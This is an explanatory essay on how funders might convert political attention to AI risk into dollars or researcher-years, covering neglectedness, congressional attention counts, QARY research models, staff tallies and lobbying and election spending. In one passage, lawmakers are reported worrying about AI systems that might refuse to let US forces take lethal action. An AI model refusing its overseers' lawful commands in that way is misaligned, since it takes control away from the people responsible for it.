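# Converting political attention into dollars or researcher-years when setting priorities for AI risk

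## What is being compared, and what a conversion has to do

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence systems will cause catastrophic harm, for instance by pursuing goals that their developers did not intend and can no longer correct. People try to reduce this risk through alignment research and governance work. Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Governance work is research and advocacy on the laws, standards and agreements that constrain AI development. Charitable funders pay for both and can count what they pay for in dollars or researcher-years (one full-time researcher working for one year). Governance work also depends on political attention, or salience, which is the time, public statements and agenda space that lawmakers, officials and voters give to an issue. Attention isn't measured in either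 unit, so several people have tried to convert it into money or research time to compare the two kinds of work on one scale.

Suppose a funder has $1 million to split between alignment research and governance advocacy, meaning paid work to persuade decision-makers to adopt policies. A colleague advises sending most of it to research, because AI risk is already "getting plenty of political attention". The colleague treats attention as a resource, assumes that governance already has a lot of it, and concludes that another dollar there does less good. To check this, the funder would have to know how much attention there is, what it is directed at, and how much a given amount of it reduces the good done by the next dollar of advocacy.

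### Neglectedness

The colleague is using neglectedness, or how few resources a problem already receives, as a guide to how much one more unit would achieve. The idea is common in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good. It rests on diminishing returns, because early money in a field goes to the best projects and later money to whatever remains. A common model assumes that the good done grows with the logarithm of the resources R. The marginal value (the good done by one more unit) is then k/R, where k reflects how much the problem matters and how readily it yields to effort. If k is the same for two fields, and one has $10 million a year and the other $100 million, a dollar does ten times as much good in the first.

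The k/R rule is a guess about the shape of a curve, and the real curve may have a different shape. Attention is also a poor substitute for R, because some advocacy produces attention and some relies on it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each member of Congress who takes AI risk seriously has an independent 2% chance of getting a certain safety provision into law. With four such members the provision has about an 8% chance, and with forty about 55%. Attention has grown tenfold, so under the k/R rule the next dollar should do a tenth as much good. In this example, the effect depends on what the dollar buys. Winning over one more member adds 1.8 percentage points when there are four and 0.9 when there are forty, so that work has lost half its value. Drafting a sound provision has become seven times more valuable, since a draft is useless without a member to introduce it. Plenty of attention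 would then be a reason to spend somewhat less on winning over members and much more on drafting.

Returns may also rise before they fall. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, argues that a single conversation with a policymaker changes almost nothing, and that people come round when several independent voices repeat the same point. If so, the fourth briefing does more than the first, and a funder should not stay away because three have already happened. The author reports hearing from senior people that an institution was "already covered" when the coverage amounted to one talk in 2023. The author discloses running an organisation that does this kind of advocacy, which is a reason to discount the estimate of how neglected the work is. Even so, it remains possible that repetition increases returns, which the k/R rule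 leaves out. The rule also gives different answers for different resources. Governance advocacy looks crowded if R is attention and sparse if R is staff, with about 3.6 researchers to each advocate in US AI governance by the essay's figures.

### How much attention there is

The CeSIA essay reports that 40 current members of the US Congress, about 7% of the 535, have publicly discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) or loss of control over AI systems. In a later comment the author gives 39, of whom 18 are Republicans and 21 Democrats. The essay also reports that the number rose from a handful in early 2023 and doubled about every 5.5 months, but these two claims are inconsistent. Forty months at that pace would multiply the count by about 150, which would put the starting figure at a quarter of one member. Growth from five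 members to forty over the same period would mean doubling about every thirteen months. Perhaps the faster pace describes only the recent part of the series. It cannot continue for long in any case, since the count would go from 40 to all 535 members in under two years.

An earlier count found half as many. *What Washington Says About AGI* (2026), published in January, used one language model to search for every member's public statements on AI and a second to score them, and counted roughly 20 members as "AGI-pilled", slang for taking the prospect of AGI seriously. The difference between 20 in January and 40 in the summer doesn't establish that the number doubled, because the counts used different tests and a stricter threshold in January could account for the whole gap. *What Washington Says About AGI* also warns that summarising people's beliefs is subjective and noisy, and says that much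 of its analysis was "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI system wrote the code. A more useful figure may be the 151 members for whom the model found no substantial statement about AI. That leaves some 380 who have talked about AI, of whom perhaps 20 to 40 have talked about the part of it that worries alignment researchers.

Both counts predate the autumn of 2026. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that by September lawmakers of both parties were floating AI proposals, after cyber incidents had raised fears that developers were losing control of their most advanced models. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), no prominent American politician had called for an outright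 ban before. The Sanders bill would not change a headcount, because *What Washington Says About AGI* already listed him, and a member who goes from a remark to a bill counts once either way. The CeSIA essay tries to capture this difference by grading policymakers from Level 0 (aware that serious people see a big problem) to Level 3 (pushing for safety even at some cost). It places the public discussions in Congress at Level 0 or 1 and finds roughly three members at Level 3.

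Polls of voters put attention to AI anywhere from 1% to 64%, mostly depending on how the question is worded. In October 2026, 64% of Americans agreed that AI is developing too fast, in a survey by the Associated Press and the polling centre NORC (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The same month, 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy, which put AI eleventh of sixteen issues (Pew Research Center, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). In another AP-NORC survey, around four in ten voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for the next Congress, compared with eight in ten for the cost of living (National Herald, *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*).

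All of these questions mention AI to the respondent. Pew also asked voters to name, without a list, what they most wanted congressional candidates to talk about. The Lithuanian newspaper Kauno diena reports in *JAV kadencijos vidurio rinkimai* that 29% named the economy and 9% named the runner-up, ethics in government, so AI cannot have done better than 9%. Gallup (2026) asks, again without a list, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table has no row for AI. The nearest row, "Advancement of computers/technology", drew 1% or less in every month from March to September 2026, while in September 30% named the government and poor leadership, 13% inflation and 10% immigration. Some people who fear losing their jobs to AI may be counted under unemployment, but that row also had only 1%. Open-ended questions match the funder's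 problem more closely, because agenda space is scarce and a lawmaker can give it to AI only by taking it from something else.

Attention also takes the form of meetings. Some leave a public record (in 2023, 84 of 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI were with industry), but many leave none. The news report *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* describes a meeting held while other members were debating surveillance powers, the war with Iran and funding for the Department of Homeland Security. Those present raised federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, pornographic images made from a person's likeness, AI systems that might refuse to let US forces take lethal action, and the technology's energy use. The whole meeting would count as attention to AI, but perhaps very little of it would count as attention to AI risk.

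### What "worth X dollars" can mean

Even once the amount of attention is settled, "this much attention is worth X dollars" has at least three meanings, and they can give different values for the same event. The House hearing "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead" is a good example. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes the policy researcher Peter Wildeford as saying that a routine session on competition with China had turned into the most serious discussion of AGI Congress had ever held. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether a loss of control by any state could give rise to an independent AGI, and that Representative Dusty Johnson suspected the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many committee members.

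Suppose a similar hearing takes two hours from each of 20 members and another 60 hours from their aides, 100 hours in all. The dollar figures that follow are made up.

Replacement cost is what it would cost to obtain the same amount of attention. If an advocacy group can arrange half-hour briefings with members and aides for $600 each, including staff and overheads, 100 hours of attention would take 200 briefings and cost $120,000.

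Opportunity cost is the value of the best other use of a resource. Suppose the best other use of the committee's hearing time was reviewing a doubtful procurement contract, with a one-in-ten chance of saving the Treasury $4 million. The hearing's opportunity cost was then $400,000 in expected savings.

To estimate marginal value, suppose the funder would give up $20 million of alignment research for Congress to pass a law requiring outside tests of the most advanced models, and judges that the hearing raised the chance of such a law by a tenth of a percentage point. The hearing then did as much good as $20,000 of alignment research.

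The hearing was worth $120,000, $400,000 or $20,000, depending on the measure. The $400,000 is a cost to the public, which a committee chair should care about. The funder has no committee time to give up and can mostly ignore that cost, unless the hearing displaced something else the funder values. The $120,000 is what a substitute would cost, but that gives no reason to buy one, and a funder who paid it for a $20,000 benefit would lose $100,000. Only the $20,000, the marginal value to the funder, belongs in a comparison with research. Prices and salaries are easy to look up and marginal values are not, so it is tempting to use a price instead.

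### What an exchange rate needs

An exchange rate is how many units of one resource would do as much good, at the margin, as one unit of another. For attention a convenient test unit is the legislator-hour: one hour that a national legislator or a policy aide spends on AI risk. If V_L is the good done by one more legislator-hour and V_$ the good done by one more dollar of alignment research, the exchange rate is

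e = V_L / V_$

in dollars per hour. In the example 100 legislator-hours did as much good as $20,000 of research, so e is $200. The funder also needs c, the cost of bringing about one more legislator-hour, which at $600 per half-hour briefing is $1,200. The next dollar should go to advocacy if e is greater than c. Here it is not, and research gets the money. Had the hearing raised the chance of the law by a full percentage point, e would be $2,000 and the advice would reverse. Nobody can measure the difference between a tenth of a point and a whole one, and most of the difficulty in what follows comes from that.

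A usable rate needs a unit defined well enough that two people with the same evidence count the same number of hours. Such a unit is hard to define even for public documents. The CeSIA essay draws on 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance. Its author searched them for the word "takeover" and found it in one. A commenter had a language model look for concern about loss of control or catastrophic misalignment, and it flagged 108. The author then reread, also with a model's help, the 64 that a tool had tagged as being about AI pursuing its own goals, and judged that about nine were about extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence. One, nine and 108 are all defensible counts. The same problem arises with the hearing. If only a quarter of its 100 hours concerned AI risk, and the rest went to competition with China, the same $20,000 of good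 is divided among 25 legislator-hours and e becomes $800. Comparing that with a c of $1,200 per hour is also a mistake unless the briefings stick to AI risk for the whole half hour.

A conversion also has to include the direction of the effect, since an hour of attention can do harm. *What Washington Says About AGI* counts Representatives Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie as taking AGI seriously, but their concern is losing an AI race to China. An hour that strengthens that concern may speed up AI development. In the Pew Research Center survey, 61% of voters disliked leaders who support building data centres nearby, which might slow AI down or might only cause the data centres to be built elsewhere. The CeSIA essay attributes to Richard Ngo the worry that raising awareness without concrete proposals encourages racing and the founding of new AI companies. Its author accepts part of this but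 replies that advocates now have clear proposals to offer.

A conversion is less reliable when some hours do harm than when hours simply do little good. If 60 hours out of 100 each do $500 of good and the other 40 each do $450 of harm, the average hour is worth $120. If ten of the good hours were harmful instead, the average would fall to $25. An estimate of e from such a mixture depends almost entirely on the proportion of good to harmful hours, which is the factor least likely to carry over from one year or committee to the next.

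Last, the rate has to hold steady over the range in which someone uses it. At $1,200 an hour, the funder's $1 million buys about 830 legislator-hours, or an hour and a half for every member of Congress. A rate worked out from one hearing covers only 100 legislator-hours. If the CeSIA essay is right about repetition, later hours are worth more than early ones, up to some point, but if the easiest members to persuade come first, later hours are worth less. The rate also has to hold over time. Advocacy money takes a year or more to spend, and a cyber incident like the one that set off the proposals of September 2026 could change what an hour with a senator is worth before half the money is spent.

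## Converting between dollars and researcher-years

To compare the funder's $1 million with hours of attention, we first need to convert it into research, so we need the cost of a researcher-year. Besides the researcher's salary, that cost includes payroll taxes, rent, computing and the wages of staff who do no research themselves.

### The price of a researcher-year

The job board Orbyt Jobs (2026) puts average pay for an AI safety researcher in the United States at $195,000, with the middle half of salaries between $145,000 and $255,000. These figures are rough estimates and exclude all costs except pay.

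An organisation's budget includes costs beyond salaries. Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy, set out two plans for 2026 in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025): $4.1 million for 12.93 full-time-equivalent staff (counting part-time posts as fractions of full-time ones), or $5.1 million for 16.02. Both come to just under $320,000 per person. The difference between the plans is closer to what a funder buys, and the cost per person is nearly the same. An extra $1 million pays for 3.09 more staff, or about $324,000 each.

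From here on, a researcher-year costs $320,000, so the funder's $1 million buys about 3.1 of them. A researcher-year is 50 weeks of 40 hours, which makes one hour of research cost $160. At the earlier example's exchange rate of $200 per legislator-hour, a legislator-hour is worth 1.25 hours of research. The $1,200 it cost to bring about one more legislator-hour would buy 7.5 hours of research.

The figure is probably too low, because Forethought's headcount includes staff who do no research, so the cost per researcher must be higher than the cost per head. By one reader's account, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older technical group, budgeted about half its 2019 spending for research personnel. At that ratio, a $195,000 salary implies $390,000 per researcher-year. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that funds and promotes safety research, assumed $500,000 for a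 research scientist in 2023. Dividing an organisation's spending by someone else's count of its staff gives less reliable estimates. FAR.AI, a technical safety group, spent $8.6 million in 2024, according to the second-hand summary of its tax filing in Longterm Wiki's *Far Ai Inc*, and a 2025 tally of the field lists it with 15 staff. That comes to $573,000 per person, which may be high because the tally missed people or because the group pays for more than its own researchers.

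Using $400,000 per researcher-year instead would reduce every count of researcher-years below by a fifth. An error of that size, or even a factor of two, is small compared with the errors from weighting researcher-years for quality.

### Quality-adjusted research years

Converting researcher-years to dollars at a single price ignores the difference between a first-year student's work and a leading scientist's. In 2023, CAIS commissioned models that account for this difference so that it could compare programmes that bring people into the field. Their unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* defines one QARY as 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability for the machine-learning community. The scientist is at peak productivity and works on something as relevant to safety as adversarial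 robustness (making models hold up against inputs designed to fool them). Any other kind of research year counts for more or less than one QARY.

For each participant in a programme the modellers calculate

QARYs = s × a × ∫ h(t) · r(t) · p(t) · d(t) · q(t) dt

over the 60 years from the programme's start. Here s is the weight for the person's role and a the weight for ability. Inside the integral, h is time spent on research, r the relevance of the topic, p productivity compared with the person's peak, d the discount for work done later, and q the chance that the person is still working in AI. They do this twice, once with the programme and once without, and the difference is the benefit.

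Their simplest case is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and working from year 2 to year 60. With the programme, they would work on adversarial robustness (relevance 1), and without it, on something unrelated to safety (relevance 0). The programme therefore adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student, or 11.6 in total, which is 58 QARYs per $1 million.

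The real weights differ much more between people. An hour from a professor counts as ten hours from a scientist, and an hour from an engineer or a PhD student counts as a tenth of a scientist's hour. A PhD student's weight rises to about 0.67 after graduation, to reflect the chance of becoming a scientist or a professor. The ability weight ranges from 0.9 to 1.5 for the student programmes. The relevance weight is 0 for topics that CAIS thinks have little to do with safety, 10 for trojans (hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model), and up to 100 for the topics it rates highest.

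The modellers value research 20% less for each year it is delayed, because early entrants to a field attract others. They guess that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, would have 20% more researchers had it begun a year earlier. They also find 30% plausible, and acknowledge that others expect the best safety work to need more advanced models. The disagreement matters a great deal over the eight years it takes a third-year undergraduate to finish a doctorate. At a 20% discount, one research year now is worth six research years then. If research instead gains 20% in value each year, it is worth 0.23 of one. The discount also makes the results dated, since a year of research in 2026 is worth only about half a year in 2023 (0.8³ = 0.51).

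The estimate for CAIS's $50,000 programme of stipends for undergraduate researchers depends heavily on the weights applied. It starts at 28 QARYs under the assumptions of the simple case. Career probabilities and role weights raise it to 130, and ability and relevance, mostly relevance, raise it to 900. Allowances for time, productivity and people leaving the field then cut it to 17.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million | Cost per QARY |
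|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (high-school students) | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 | $210,000 |
| Summer course in machine-learning safety | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 | $52,000 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 | $7,000 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 | $2,900 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge (a prize) | $65,000 | 26 | 390 | $2,500 |
| Conference workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 | $310 |
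| Conference social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 | $35 |
| Baseline: scientist on trojans, one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 | $6,000 |
| Baseline: PhD student on trojans, five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 | $29,000 |

The last column gives the cost per QARY, which is the figure a funder would want. A QARY costs $35 at a social event and $210,000 through the Atlas Fellowship, a 6,000-fold difference. The modellers don't conclude that a funder should stop paying researchers and pay for socials instead, since a social can't absorb much more money, and they warn that a low-scoring programme may still belong in a portfolio. The Atlas figure is especially shaky because the organisers were too busy to discuss its inputs with the modellers.

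The modellers describe most of the inputs as second-hand estimates made after a short moment of thought, then adjusted for consistency and for differences of opinion between CAIS staff and outside practitioners. Relevance affects the results most, and they accept that two reasonable views of it could put results three orders of magnitude apart. For example, their estimate for the Trojan Detection Challenge rises from 26 QARYs to 490 in a hypothetical variant with somewhat less prize money and a topic they rate ten times as relevant.

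### Objections to the baselines

Commenters questioned the two baselines, which are meant to show what the same money would do if it paid a researcher. One asked how a scientist could produce 84 years of research in one year. The reply was that the scientist has ten times average ability and works on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, which gives 100 years, and that discounting within the year and slightly less than peak productivity reduce this to 84. The same commenter was still puzzled about why the scientist gets one year of funding and the PhD student five.

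The PhD student's 8.7 starts from the same hundredfold boost, reduced by a role weight of 0.1, productivity of about half and a heavy discount over five years. The student costs $50,000 a year, a tenth as much as the scientist, and each hour of the student's work counts for a tenth as much, so these two differences cancel out. The student is less cost-effective because of lower productivity and later work.

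Someone else looked for the tenfold ability in the public code and found every ability setting equal to one. Nobody in the discussion explained this. The difference would matter because the tenfold ability gives the baseline scientist an advantage over participants in the other programmes, who have roughly average ability. Without it, the scientist produces 8.4 QARYs, or 17 per $1 million, and falls behind the summer course. On the professional side, a commenter calculated that the conference social must add about half a QARY per attendee, which they found surprising for one event. It is more surprising given that the modellers counted roughly anyone who stayed longer than five minutes as an attendee.

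The baselines can be recalculated at $320,000 per researcher-year. A million dollars then buys 3.1 researcher-years, which is about 260 QARYs if the money goes to exceptional people working on trojans and 2.6 if it goes to average scientists working on adversarial robustness. The hundredfold difference comes from two weights, which are CAIS's judgements about people and topics. A funder who judges either differently can get almost any figure within that range, or one outside it.

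The models have a more basic limit when applied to political attention. They assign value only to technical research, so the work of a politician or lobbyist is worth zero QARYs, and so is a legislator-hour. The modellers know this and suggest that an organisation could set a fixed exchange rate between QARYs and other goods, but the funder doesn't have that rate.

### Weighting by experience

A career calculator that a university student built in spring 2026 uses a much simpler quality weight. It counts each of a new graduate's first two years as 0.30 of an average researcher-year, the third and fourth as 0.70 each, and each later year as 0.80. Someone who graduates in 2029, with about 3.6 working years before the calculator's assumed AGI date, contributes 2 × 0.30 + 1.6 × 0.70, or about 1.7 quality-adjusted years.

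The 0.30 comes from a 1989 study of Norwegian universities, in which the more prolific half of tenured staff produced almost 85% of the output. The other half produced about 15%, or 0.30 times the average per person. The student assumed that new graduates perform like the less productive half, but the study compared established academics. It doesn't show that people start in the lower half or leave it on the schedule the weights assume. In May 2026 the student corrected a forecast used elsewhere in the calculator, which had put the chance of AI catastrophe at 0.75% instead of 25%. The correction doesn't affect the experience weights, but the student warned that other numbers were likely to be wrong.

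If all researchers cost the same, a quality-adjusted year would cost about $1.07 million from a first-year researcher and $400,000 from a fifth-year one. Juniors earn less, so the real gap is narrower. The CAIS discount favours research done sooner. For the same person, it makes the fifth year worth 0.41 times the first, while the experience weights make it worth 2.7 times the first. Together they make the fifth year worth about 9% more than the first, but the discount and the weights are both guesses, and 9% is well within the error of either.

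### Asking employers what a hire is worth

One can also estimate a researcher's value directly, by asking employers how much money they would accept in place of one. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours asked leaders of effective altruism organisations this in 2017 and 2018. People still cite the answers as evidence that staff are worth far more than donations, though the answers are old and covered organisations of many kinds.

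80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* reports a 2017 survey in which leaders estimated how much money would have made up for not having a typical recent hire for three years. The median answer for a junior hire was $250,000, and about a third of respondents named more than $500,000. For a senior hire, some named more than $10 million. According to 80,000 Hours' *2018 talent gaps survey*, organisations would usually forgo several hundred thousand dollars in donations to have the right junior person three years earlier, and more than $1 million for the right senior one.

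Per year of work, the 2017 junior median is about $83,000 and the highest senior answers are above $3.3 million, a 40-fold range. Even $83,000 would be a substantial premium if it comes on top of salary. Yet the same organisations were hiring slowly, perhaps 30 to 50 people a year between them, and turning away candidates who looked qualified. If another person were worth a million dollars more than they cost, one would expect the organisations to recruit faster.

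80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) offers several explanations. The leaders may have guessed wrong. People in the same role may differ greatly in productivity, so a proven hire is worth much more than the next applicant. Keeping someone also saves the cost of another recruitment round. An organisation that can raise money easily also has little use for more. If a director can raise another $1 million with a few weeks' work, their willingness to give up $1 million for a colleague reflects how easily they can raise money more than how valuable the colleague is.

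A funder needs to know the value of the next hire, but the surveys measured the value of hires that had already worked out. The 2018 answers are even harder to use because leaders were asked to imagine the person stopping work for them or for anyone else. They therefore had to estimate the loss to the world, which an employer has no special knowledge of. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* again asked how valuable different hires were, this time of 25 people who had attended a meeting of leaders in the movement. A shorter version sent to other organisations drew only seven replies.

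### How many people there are

Judging how neglected AI safety is by its staff requires a count of the people working on it. The fullest count, from September 2025, is about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The same compiler's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. The compiler searched for organisations, with help from an AI research tool, then used team pages, LinkedIn and published work to estimate how many people at each were working on safety. The compiler calls the final numbers intuitive guesses.

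Readers found errors in both directions. The tally lists 25 governance staff at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone at the centre thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The tally also lists one technical group twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. Readers had made similar complaints about the 2022 edition. One commenter argued that there were about 55 non-technical researchers, and the compiler removed two organisations that turned out to have no full-time non-technical researchers.

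On the other side, a member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley said it had about 18 technical staff, compared with 10 in the tally, and pointed out that many academics do safety work without calling it that. Chinese groups are largely missing from the tally. Another reader noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years and inferred that the current total might be too low by 50% to 100%.

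The tally of 500 also includes people whom charitable funders don't pay. At least 85 of them work for the European AI Office and its British and American counterparts. The organisations labelled as advocacy in the tally have a total of 79 staff worldwide.

A separate count from the spring of 2025 lists 202.5 researchers and 55.75 advocates in US AI governance, which gives the ratio of 3.6 to one used in the CeSIA essay. The person who made the count was running an advocacy group that most institutional donors had declined to fund, and was arguing that money should move from research to advocacy. They went through organisations' websites and LinkedIn pages and classified people by job title, splitting managers and support staff between the two groups. The count excludes government employees, unaffiliated professors, and people who recruit or raise funds for the field. The list is not public.

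The omissions affect the ratio of researchers to advocates, but not hugely. The count leaves out the compiler's own group, whose 10 staff would lower the ratio to 3.1 if counted as advocates. It also leaves out the forecasting organisation Epoch AI, whose 22 people would raise the ratio to 4.0 if counted as researchers. Many researchers also brief officials. The compiler allows for this by assuming that all researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy, at half the effectiveness of a professional advocate, which gives about 180 researchers to 65 advocates, or 2.8.

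The evidence for 2026 is patchy. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) estimated in March that about 373 people worked on safety at four leading AI companies, or 3.4% of their staff. Some 200 of these were at OpenAI, where the 2025 tally has 25 in technical and governance roles together. Hiring can't explain an eightfold gap in six months, so the two counts must use different definitions of a safety job. A review of hiring published that spring said the field still lacked a reliable headcount. It also included a forecast that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish technical research fellowships in 2026. If even a quarter of them found jobs in the field, the 2025 total for technical staff would be badly out of date.

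At $320,000 per person per year, 600 technical staff cost about $192 million a year, 500 non-technical staff $160 million, and the 79 people at advocacy organisations $25 million. Under the k/R rule, if k is the same for all three groups, a dollar of non-technical work would do 1.2 times as much good as a dollar of technical research, and a dollar of advocacy 7.6 times as much. Doubling the technical count to allow for the people it missed would double both ratios.

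## Using lobbying expenditure as the price of political attention

The staff counts show how many people work on getting lawmakers' attention, but not what an hour of that attention costs. Companies often pay for access to lawmakers, and US law requires them to report how much. One way to price attention is to add up these payments and treat the total as the market rate.

### How the conversion works

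Lobbying is contact with lawmakers or officials on behalf of a client or employer to influence what the government does. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, lobbying firms and organisations with their own lobbyists file reports with Congress every quarter. A lobbying firm reports what each client paid it. An organisation with in-house lobbyists reports everything it spent on lobbying, including fees to outside firms. Both list the issues they lobbied on but give a single dollar figure for all of them.

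To get a price, one picks the filings that count as lobbying on AI, adds up the dollar amounts to get a total S, and divides by H, the number of legislator-hours that went to AI in the same period:

price per legislator-hour = S / H

Nobody records H, so the funder has to assume it. If each of the 535 members' offices spends five hours a week on AI, counting the member and aides together, for 50 weeks a year, H is about 134,000 legislator-hours. If S is $130 million, a published total for 2025, an hour costs about $970. This is close to the $1,200 an hour for briefings in the earlier example, and it would pay for about six hours of research. But the agreement means little, because both H and the cost of a briefing are made up, and S depends heavily on which filings are counted.

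### Which filings count

The $130 million comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026), which reports that lobbying firms earned almost that much from AI-related work in 2025. It excludes what companies spend on their own lobbyists, which is most of the largest companies' lobbying spending. In the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft paid outside firms about $772,000 for AI-related lobbying and spent nearly $2.4 million on lobbying overall, according to Oprysko's *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (2026). Anthropic paid outside firms $490,000 and spent $1.6 million in total, while OpenAI paid them $330,000 and spent $1 million. Those two totals come from *$653 million in Campaign Contributions, Armies of Lobbyists* (2026), a newsletter from The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies. Outside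 firms got about a third of the money in all three cases. But tripling the $130 million would give too high a total, because many smaller clients have no lobbyists of their own and spend only on outside firms.

The figures are also inconsistent over time. Oprysko puts AI-related earnings at more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% on a year earlier, which implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025. But Bloomberg Government described the $37.2 million earned in the last quarter of 2025 as a record. The definition or the underlying data must have changed, and that may explain part of the apparent jump from $37.2 million to $53 million.

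Issue One, a group that wants to reduce the influence of money in politics, starts from a list of companies instead. Its *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports that 11 large technology companies and their trade associations spent $41.8 million between January and June 2026. (A subheading on the same page wrongly assigns the sum to April to June.) The total covers their federal lobbying on all subjects. Meta accounts for about $13 million of it, and in the second quarter Meta's lobbyists worked on online child safety, privacy and energy infrastructure as well as AI transparency, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia, whose business is mostly AI, account for about $8.3 million. The company figures also vary by source. For the second quarter, Axios reports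 $3.57 million for Google, while Issue One reports $5.3 million for its parent company, Alphabet.

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million from July to September, up 22% on the previous quarter. The companies' own filings add up to only $5.79 million: $2.15 million from Nvidia, $2.11 million from Anthropic and $1.53 million from OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to accounting, since Nvidia uses a definition of lobbying from the tax code and the other two use the one in the disclosure law. The different definitions make the companies hard to compare, but they can't explain how the same three numbers produce two totals. POGO may have added the outside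 firms' reports to company totals that already included those fees.

On the other side, someone urging donors to fund advocacy wrote that the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, the largest AI safety group allowed to lobby without limit, spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025. That ranking is doubtful, since the same appeal lists other groups that have received millions. The figure also leaves out companies that lobby on safety rules, such as Anthropic, whose filings include AI safety standards.

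The table applies the same 134,000 legislator-hours a year to each total, scaling the shorter periods up to a full year.

| Count | Period | What it adds up | Total | Implied price per legislator-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oprysko | Jan–Mar 2026 | Lobbying firms' AI-related earnings | over $53 million | $1,590 |
| Bloomberg Government | 2025 | Lobbying firms' AI-related earnings | almost $130 million | $970 |
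| Issue One | Jan–Jun 2026 | All federal lobbying by 11 companies and their trade associations | $41.8 million | $630 |
| POGO | Jul–Sep 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | $7.5 million | $220 |
| Infobae | Jul–Sep 2026 | The same three, from their own filings | $5.79 million | $170 |
| Safety group's claimed spending | 2025 | One organisation's lobbying | $310,000 | $2 |

The price ranges from $2 to $1,590 an hour with the number of hours held fixed. If the funder cares only about hours spent on AI risk, and those are a twentieth of the total, every price in the last column is 20 times higher, and the $130 million works out to about $19,400 an hour. All these totals are federal, so they exclude the more than $39 million that AI and cryptocurrency companies together spent on California politics in 2025, according to the Tech Oversight Project.

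### Spending on the 2026 elections

Companies and their owners also try to influence lawmaking by spending on elections. Much of this money goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. Two networks of super PACs took opposing sides on AI in the November 2026 elections. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants light federal rules that override state laws. Public First, backed by Anthropic and its chief executive, wants stronger safeguards.

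AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million, by its own count, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, for a total of about $117 million. The larger total probably includes money that didn't go to congressional races, such as the more than $2 million Leading the Future spent on the Republican candidate for governor of Florida. Announced budgets are even less reliable. Leading the Future said it had commitments of $140 million, but its spending and the roughly $20 million it has left add up to about half of that.

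*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that $21.3 million of the $50.7 million the two networks put into primaries was spent for or against one candidate in a New York Democratic primary, Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. The result could be seen as a win for opponents of regulation, or as the two sides spending over $20 million on a choice between two candidates who both wanted AI to be safer.

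Spending per winning candidate is a poor measure of the price of a seat, because it counts candidates who would have won anyway. Public First spent $6.3 million per winner, with 10 of its 17 congressional candidates winning. Leading the Future spent $1.3 million per winner, with 41 of its 48 candidates winning and two races still uncalled. Leading the Future's figure is lower partly because it backed many candidates in safe seats, where its money made less difference.

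A candidate who wins with a donor's help may still not do what the donor wants. The Florida candidate, Byron Donalds, won but came out in favour of state AI rules that Leading the Future's funders oppose.

### What political economists have found

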